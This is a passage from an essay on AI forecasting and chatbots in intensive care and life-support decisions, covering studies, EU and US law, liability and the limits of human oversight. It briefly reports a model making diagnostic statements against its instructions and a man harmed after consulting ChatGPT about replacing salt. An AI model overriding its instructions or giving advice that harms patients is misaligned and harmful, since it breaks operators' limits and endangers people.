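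The failures matter more here than they would in a booking system. In one conversation, the model made diagnostic statements despite its instructions, and in two others it kept repeating a question. Rahman and colleagues traced these faults to how the software stored the conversation, and the faults did not recur after they fixed it. When some seriously ill patients became tearful, the system replied "I completely understand", a phrase clinicians learn to avoid because they haven't had the patient's experience.

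The study did not test whether doctors used the answers or whether anyone's treatment changed. Still, if Marsh had answered these questions on an earlier hospital visit, Claire would now have her mother's own words about what matters to her.

### Relatives who bring their own chatbot

Patients can use AI that their hospital doesn't control. For *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients to keep diaries for four weeks about their use of language models. The patients used the models to understand medical jargon, prepare for talks with clinicians, negotiate decisions and find emotional support. Cao and colleagues conclude that this changed the balance of agency, trust and power between patients and clinicians. The patients had a range of conditions, including a perforated eardrum, so the study provides little evidence about families of dying patients. Diaries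 also can't show whether the decisions were better.

Claire could gain in similar ways. A chatbot could explain at midnight what noradrenaline does, or help her turn "I don't trust this" into a question about when her mother last had a sedative. This would give her more influence at the meeting, but no more authority.

In the best-known success, the patient's relative was also a doctor. Edward Patrick, an anaesthetist in the British health service, learned that his mother, Ann, was close to death in a Nottingham hospital. She had Parkinson's disease and continuous seizures that her doctors struggled to explain. According to the Hindustan Times's account of his interview with the Sunday Times, he entered her symptoms, scans and test results into an AI tool, which suggested a vitamin B6 deficiency linked to her Parkinson's medication. He told the medical team, they gave her the vitamin by infusion,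 and the seizures stopped almost immediately.

The accounts differ on details that affect what the AI contributed. Patrick's brother had already texted him to suggest a vitamin deficiency. According to Newsbeast's *Η μητέρα του πάθαινε επιληπτικές κρίσεις και κινδύνευε να πεθάνει*, a Greek report, the idea came from an internet search, and Patrick at first set it aside. NDTV's *'She Only Had Hours'* says that the symptoms had gone unexplained for months and that further tests confirmed the diagnosis, which the other two reports don't mention.

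Even if every detail is right, one recovery can't show how often such advice helps. If a thousand families asked a chatbot about a dying relative, newspapers could print the same story whether its answers saved ten lives or five hundred. Patrick also knew which results to enter and could judge whether the answer was plausible. The duty neurologist thanked him for looking into it, and a vitamin infusion was fairly safe to try. Doctors might be less receptive, sometimes with good reason, to a relative without his training who proposed a riskier drug.

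Relatives made such discoveries before chatbots existed. In 2016, Michelle Dickinson spent the night researching her husband's sudden confusion after an operation and linked it to a lack of thiamine, another B vitamin. Solicitors Journal's *Dickinson v Newcastle upon Tyne Hospitals* reports that the hospital had prescribed the vitamin but given him almost none. Treatment began the next day, but he later developed a severe disorder and has not walked since. In both families, someone kept looking for an explanation and found doctors who listened, which may matter as much as the search tool.

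Most people get less from a chatbot than its test scores suggest. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases, but people using them did so in less than 35 per cent, no better than people who used other sources of their choice. The chatbot users often left out important information or failed to pick the right suggestion from the answer. Newer models may question users more carefully, but patients and families would still have to know what to tell them.

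Patients can also come to harm after consulting a chatbot. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Audrey Eichenberger and colleagues, describes a 60-year-old man who replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not tell exactly what the chatbot had advised.

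With life support, a more likely harm is a longer and angrier dispute. Suppose a chatbot gives Marsh a one in three chance, and Claire concludes that the consultant is hiding something. If the answer points to a treatable cause, the team can test for it, as the Nottingham doctors could. If it is only a more hopeful number, the team should ask what Claire typed, since she may not have known about the kidney failure or the brain scan. Dismissing the answer without reading it would probably confirm her suspicion.

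### What families need besides an answer

David Wendler and Annette Rid reviewed 40 studies in *The effect on surrogates of making treatment decisions for others* (2011). They found that at least a third of surrogates, the people who decide on a patient's behalf, suffered stress, guilt or doubt, often for months and sometimes for years. Knowing what the patient wanted often eased this distress. This is the best argument that a preference predictor could comfort Claire, but the relatives in those studies had usually heard the patient's wishes from the patient, and a percentage from a model may not have the same effect.

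More time to talk can help relatives. In *A communication strategy and brochure for relatives of patients dying in the ICU* (2007), Alexandre Lautrette and colleagues tested longer family meetings and a bereavement brochure in 22 French intensive care units. Meetings typically lasted 30 minutes instead of 20, and relatives spoke for 14 minutes instead of 5. Three months later, 45 per cent of these relatives had symptoms of post-traumatic stress, compared with 69 per cent after usual care. The benefit probably came partly from being able to speak, and a forecast does not give relatives that opportunity.

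More information can also fail to help, or even hurt. In *Effect of Palliative Care–Led Meetings for Families of Patients With Chronic Critical Illness* (2016), Shannon Carson and colleagues tested meetings led by palliative care specialists for families of patients with long critical illnesses. The meetings did not reduce relatives' anxiety or depression, and those who attended reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

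The closest test of computer-generated advice is a trial by Christopher Cox and colleagues, *Effects of a Personalized Web-Based Decision Aid for Surrogate Decision Makers* (2019). Their website gave families of patients on prolonged ventilation an estimate of survival, explained the options and asked about the patient's values. It slightly reduced their uncertainty about the decision, but it did not reduce their distress or bring their expectations closer to the doctors'. A similar AI system should not be promoted as comforting to families until a trial has measured their distress months later.

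An AI opinion could make the decision easier or harder for Claire to live with. If she agrees to stop treatment and the forecast, the doctors and her own memories all support that choice, she may feel less alone with it. If she continues treatment against a system's advice and her mother dies after three painful weeks, she may remember the score as a warning she ignored. Telling her that "the computer agrees" could also sound as though nobody was willing to share the responsibility with her.

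Relatives differ in how much of that responsibility they want to share. In *Are physicians' recommendations to limit life support beneficial or burdensome?* (2009), Douglas White and colleagues asked 169 surrogates whether a doctor should recommend limiting life support. Fifty-six per cent preferred a recommendation and 42 per cent did not. Before giving his own view or the system's, the consultant could ask Claire whether she wants a recommendation.

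### Telling patients that AI was used

Jodyn Platt and colleagues surveyed 2,021 American adults in *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2024), and about 63 per cent said it was "very true" that being told about the use of AI in their health care mattered to them. Giorgetti and colleagues describe a study in which patients who had undergone bowel surgery accepted AI as an adviser to the surgeon but not as the leader, and wanted the surgeon to be free to depart from its recommendations.

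In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), Joanna Cavalier and colleagues showed people replies to patients' questions. On average, people preferred the replies written by AI, but were a little less satisfied when told that AI had written them. More than three-quarters were satisfied whatever they were told, so a hospital would gain little by not disclosing its use of AI. If Claire found out later that software had drafted the consultant's condolences or shaped his forecast, she might doubt everything else he had said.

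The cancer trials show how easily patients can go uninformed. Ethics boards let the researchers in Pennsylvania and Tennessee run the prompts without patients' informed consent because they judged the risk minimal. That is reasonable for a prompt that reminds doctors to talk with their patients, but a patient may feel differently if she learns that her doctor brought up dying because a model had put her on a list.

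Telling a patient only that she was "flagged as high-risk" could frighten her needlessly. The Pennsylvania list included people with a 10 per cent risk of dying within six months, and about two-thirds of high-risk patients were still alive when the 40-week study ended. A doctor could instead tell her that software suggested having this conversation early, that most people on the list live longer than six months, and that she can put it off.

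## What do law and professional rules require?

Whether Marsh's consultant has to tell Claire that software influenced his forecast depends on where he works. Almost all the other legal requirements for hospitals using such software also vary by location. Hardly any of the rules mention life support. They regulate products, personal data and insurance, so someone has to work out how they apply to a patient on a ventilator.

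### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that a political agreement in May 2026 kept such devices in that category after a long argument. Software that forecasts Marsh's survival would very probably qualify if its maker sold it to guide treatment, because EU device law puts software in the highest risk class when decisions based on it could cause death.

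The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of sensitive uses, which includes the triage of emergency patients. A system already on the market before the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A private hospital that buys a forecasting tool in 2027 could therefore use it for a decade without any of these duties applying.

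Medical device law already applies, as do a few parts of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists transparency rules that took effect on 2 August 2026. People must now be able to tell when they are dealing with a chatbot. This rule covers a tablet that asks patients about their illness, but not a score on the consultant's screen. Hospitals must also support their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus weakened this duty, which previously required hospitals to ensure that staff understood AI.

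From 2028, makers of AI medical devices will have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseer must be able to do: understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it, and stop the system "in a safe state". For Marsh's noradrenaline pump, a safe stop would have to mean returning to manual control rather than switching off the pump.

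Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them, but it doesn't require this for a forecast that could lead a team to take a patient off a ventilator.

As the "deployer", the hospital has its own duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists. It must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears dangerous, and keep its logs for at least six months. But the article leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources and doesn't say how many patients one overseer may have. A doctor with seventeen patients to see before noon might have the required training and still not have time to question a score.

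*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, makes the related criticism that the Act concentrates on makers and does too little about design and working conditions, which also cause people to rely too much on a system. It also doubts that courts could easily enforce a duty to make people "aware" of a bias. A maker could put a warning on the screen, and nobody could easily show whether it had changed the consultant's thinking.

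Article 14 gives Claire no role, and Article 26 may not entitle her to know about the system either. Article 26's duty to inform people covers only the listed sensitive uses. Under that duty, staff would have to tell a patient about software that ranked her in an emergency queue, but not about a survival forecast that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

These rules could change before they apply. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise both device law and the AI Act's list of regulated products. During the Omnibus negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to put the AI requirements into device law. According to the industry body MedTech Europe, national governments insisted on keeping both sets of duties and prevailed. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) had warned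 that Parliament's plan would leave devices "high-risk" in name only, without meaningful duties.

The debate is now about revising device law. On 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements for AI devices and asked for rules on human oversight in health institutions, as Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports. The committee's position is not law. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, said exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

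### Decisions made solely by software

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Stopping a ventilator has such effects. When the decision uses health data, the exceptions require either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest and protects her rights. Marsh can't give explicit consent, so a hospital would need such a law before it let software decide by itself.

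Once a doctor makes the decision, Article 22 may no longer apply. European data protection authorities said in guidance adopted in 2018 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the result. The EU's Court of Justice went further in the *SCHUFA* case (2023), holding that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan.

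A hospital might face the same argument. If a team withdrew treatment from nearly every patient who scored below 10 per cent, a lawyer could say that the score had determined the decision before the doctor signed. But a doctor also examines the patient and talks to the family, which lenders don't do, and we can only guess how far the ruling applies to intensive care. The EU is also considering amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

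### The American test for decision support

In the United States, the main question is whether software is a medical device at all. If it is, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require its maker to show that it is safe and effective. Congress exempted some decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
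2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on it.

A program that read Marsh's brain scan would fail the first condition. One that gave Claire advice directly would fail the third, because she isn't a health professional. A program that made forecasts from age and past illnesses might pass, if the consultant could review the basis for them.

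The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), says that for such a review the maker should describe the intended patients, data, logic and validation results in plain language, and the software should show which patient information is missing. This would help the consultant notice that the model had no lactate reading, but it wouldn't necessarily help him work out why a neural network gave Marsh 8 per cent instead of 20. Even if he understood how engineers built the model, he might still have no way to check that figure.

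The FDA also treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. An alarm for sudden deterioration therefore gets more scrutiny than a tool for a meeting next week, even if both use the same calculation.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected exempt software to offer a list of options. Under its more lenient 2026 guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers only one option, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Marsh's case would not fit this policy. Her doctors could reasonably stop, continue or try seven more days, so a program that displayed only "stop" would leave out other defensible options.

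The fourth condition also depends on what the maker intends. If a vendor explains its software well and tells doctors to use their own judgement, the software may escape device regulation even if busy doctors on some wards follow every recommendation. The condition is sensible for deciding what the FDA should review before sale, but it gives little protection after sale.

### State laws on care, coverage and disclosure

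American states have gone further than Congress in reserving decisions to clinicians and requiring disclosure. These are some of the most relevant laws.

| Law | In force since | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Only a physician or other qualified professional may deny coverage as medically unnecessary |
| California AB 3030 | January 2025 | Clinical messages written by generative AI must say so, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them |
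| Texas SB 1188 | September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI in diagnosis must review the records it creates and tell patients |
| Texas HB 149 | January 2026 | Providers must disclose AI used in treatment to the patient or her representative, as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must personally review a denial based on medical necessity, using independent judgement |

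The Texas law of 2026 is the most useful to Claire because its disclosure rule names the patient's representative. In California, the consultant could send her a message without telling her that software had drafted it, provided he had read it first. That exemption treats a human check as a substitute for disclosure, but a relative might want to know both that software drafted the message and that a person checked it.

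The coverage laws allow only a person to issue a denial, but they can't guarantee that the person reviews the case carefully. A medical director who signs 60 denials an hour has a minute for each. California also requires the tool to use the patient's own history and not just group data, which gives a family specific grounds to challenge a denial. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, has a similar rule for the private insurers it pays. They may use a predicted length of stay to inform a decision, but they can't end coverage on the prediction alone.

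A 2024 federal anti-discrimination rule requires most hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools for patient care use race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Age was among the strongest influences in the Amsterdam model. A U.S. hospital that wanted to use a similar model would have to ask whether age was a proxy for a patient's chance of recovery or counted against her regardless of that chance.

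### Who must decide, according to the professions

Professional bodies agree that software should not make the final decision, but they differ on who should. The World Health Organization's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) says humans should remain in control of medical decisions. This rules out an autonomous system but doesn't settle whether Claire or the consultant decides. The World Medical Association, which represents national doctors' associations, adopted a statement in October 2025 saying that a physician should be kept in the loop and be responsible for clinical decisions.

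*Shared Decision Making in ICUs* (2016), a statement by the American College of Critical Care Medicine and the American Thoracic Society, recommends that clinicians and patients or surrogates normally decide together, using both medical evidence and the patient's values. Families can choose to leave more of the decision to doctors or take on more themselves. Although the statement doesn't deal with AI, a hospital that had a physician approve every AI recommendation could still breach this standard if nobody spoke to the patient or a surrogate before the plan was settled.

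Courts and licensing bodies may use these statements, which are not statutes, to judge what a competent doctor would do. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline American doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors should be able to explain their decision whether they follow an AI recommendation or depart from it. This is fairer than asking for a reason only when they disagree with the AI.

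### One decision, four versions

Liability is easiest to see when people can check a decision's result. Suppose Marsh's blood pressure falls on day ten and the system recommends a large dose of fluid. The consultant has to weigh that recommendation against Marsh's failing kidneys, because the extra fluid could build up in her lungs.

| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| He follows it | No injury from the choice, so normally no claim | Possible claims against him, the hospital and the maker |
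| He overrides it | Possible claims against him and the hospital | No injury from the choice, so normally no claim |

In the first version, he gives the fluid and her blood pressure recovers. If she later dies of pneumonia, her family would have to base any legal claim on some other mistake.

If the doctor follows bad advice from the software and the fluid harms the patient, "the computer recommended it" is not a complete defence. A court would ask whether a reasonably competent doctor would have given the fluid. His defence would be weak if her X-ray already showed fluid in her lungs, and stronger if the danger was hidden. The hospital may be liable for his negligence as his employer, or for its own negligence if it ignored earlier warnings or skipped an update. The maker may be liable if the software was defective, and failing to warn that it had not been tested on patients with kidney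 failure could count as a defect.

If the doctor rejects good advice and Marsh is harmed, the alert becomes evidence against him, but it doesn't prove negligence, because a careful doctor can have good reasons to distrust a correct recommendation. W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that a doctor who gives standard care is generally safe from liability, even when unusual AI advice would have worked better. They warned that this encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do. The legal position would change if following such systems became standard practice.

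Jurors may be less forgiving when a doctor misses a problem that AI flagged. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to judge an invented lawsuit over a missed brain bleed. About 73 per cent sided with the patient when AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50 per cent when AI had missed it too, although the radiologist made the same mistake in both versions. Real jurors might decide differently, since they hear experts and discuss the evidence together, but a doctor who expects this reaction has another reason not to override AI.

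In the fourth version, he rejects bad advice and protects her. No one sues, and his good judgement goes unrecorded unless the hospital tracks such cases.

Courts have decided very little about AI decision support. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha searched American cases for *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024) and found only 51 about physical injuries linked to software, most of it much simpler than today's AI. One of the closest is *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), in which a federal appeals court revived a claim against the maker of a hospital ordering system. The patient's family said a confusing menu had kept her from getting the oxygen monitoring her doctors intended. The case suggests that a vendor can't always avoid liability because a doctor made the selection, but a flaw in a menu is much easier to explain to a jury than one in a neural network.

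In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, so national law still governs claims against the doctor. Claimants generally have three years to sue under the directive, so a hospital that deleted the system's logs after six months, the minimum under the AI Act, could destroy the best evidence of what the consultant saw.

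### When the patient would probably have died anyway

Harm can also be hard to prove in decisions about life support. Suppose the team stops Marsh's ventilator because of a careless forecast, and experts later agree that she had a one in four chance of recovery. In many places, her family must show that she would probably have recovered without the mistake, and a one in four chance is too low to show that.

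In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords, then the highest British court, rejected a claim by a man whose delayed cancer diagnosis had cut his chance of survival from 42 to 25 per cent. Massachusetts courts, however, have allowed compensation for the lost chance itself since *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008). If a full award would be $1 million, losing a 25 per cent chance would be worth $250,000. Marsh's family could argue anywhere that withdrawal made her die sooner, but damages for a few lost days or weeks may be too small to cover the cost of the lawsuit.

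Liability is therefore a weak check on wrongly pessimistic forecasts. If a model caused the 18 avoidable deaths in the earlier example, every family might lose its case, because each patient had started with only a 20 per cent chance of survival. Texas law weakens this check further by protecting doctors who follow the state's futility procedure. A regulator may be able to act when courts can't, because it can look at the whole group of patients rather than one case at a time.

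### Does liability for the doctor alone still fit?

Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, argue that it is unreasonable for doctors to bear the whole burden of decisions they did not make alone. They call a decision support system a co-decision-maker because it combines the patient's data with medical knowledge and produces a recommendation that the doctor could follow without further thought. An X-ray, by contrast, gives the doctor information to interpret.

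In one example, a clinic buys an accurate system for detecting sepsis. Managers tell doctors to check its output instead of making full assessments, then give them more patients because checking is quicker. The doctors start approving whatever it produces. When the system makes a mistake, the doctor who approved it looks responsible, even though the clinic designed the work in a way that made the doctor unlikely to notice. Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang call a person in this position a "liability sponge", someone who takes blame that belongs partly to others.

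The sepsis example is persuasive because it identifies somebody else who made a choice. Calling the software a "co-decision-maker" is less helpful, because software has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose. Any share of liability taken from the doctor has to go to the hospital, the maker or an insurer, and Giorgetti and her co-authors accept that nobody has worked out how to divide it. Existing law lets a family sue several of these parties, but an unsafe workload or a flaw in a model is harder to prove than a doctor's signature.

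Shifting too much liability away from doctors would excuse carelessness. If the consultant had an hour, a readable explanation and a nurse telling him that Marsh had squeezed her hand, he ought to answer for ignoring the explanation and the nurse. In its guidance on large AI models, the World Health Organization raised the alternative of compensating injured patients without asking who was at fault. This would help families sooner, but someone would still have to investigate the cause so that the same system didn't injure the next patient.

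### "A human makes the final decision"

Most of these rules rely on some version of this formula. It lets a person refuse a recommendation that is obviously wrong and take account of a fact that no one entered. Claire, a court, or a licensing board can then question that person about the decision. In the EU, real human involvement also keeps a decision from being "solely" automated.

One expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". Ben Green examined 41 human oversight policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are often unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He worried that the policies could make a flawed system seem acceptable.

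Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. The reviewer can't see how it reached them, so he goes by instinct. He rejects 3 of the 10 wrong ones and 6 of the 90 right ones, and each rejection reverses the result. That leaves 7 of the system's errors and adds 6 of his own, making 13 instead of 10. The patients were worse off even though a human made every final decision. A reviewer with evidence that the system lacked could have done better than the system, as in the earlier table of overrides, but the formula doesn't distinguish between these two reviewers.

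When a person has only seconds to approve a treatment, the important choices have been made earlier. If an automatic pump asks a nurse to approve a higher dose within ten seconds, someone has already decided what happens if she doesn't answer. Waiting for her could let the patient's blood pressure collapse, while going ahead would mean treating her silence as consent. The doctor who set the dose limits and the hospital that chose the default have more control over the result than the nurse, and a record listing only "approved by nurse" would omit their part in it.

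More time doesn't help the consultant if he can't check the output. But he can judge whether researchers tested the model on patients like Marsh and whether those patients' treatment continued. The hospital should have asked both questions before it installed the software, and it is better placed than he is to take responsibility for the answers.

The formula also doesn't specify which human must decide. A hospital could satisfy it with a consultant who never speaks to Claire, a manager who approves a scoring rule, or an insurer's doctor who has never seen the patient. In Ontario, a consultant who rejected the system's advice and stopped the ventilator without Claire's consent would satisfy the formula but break the law.
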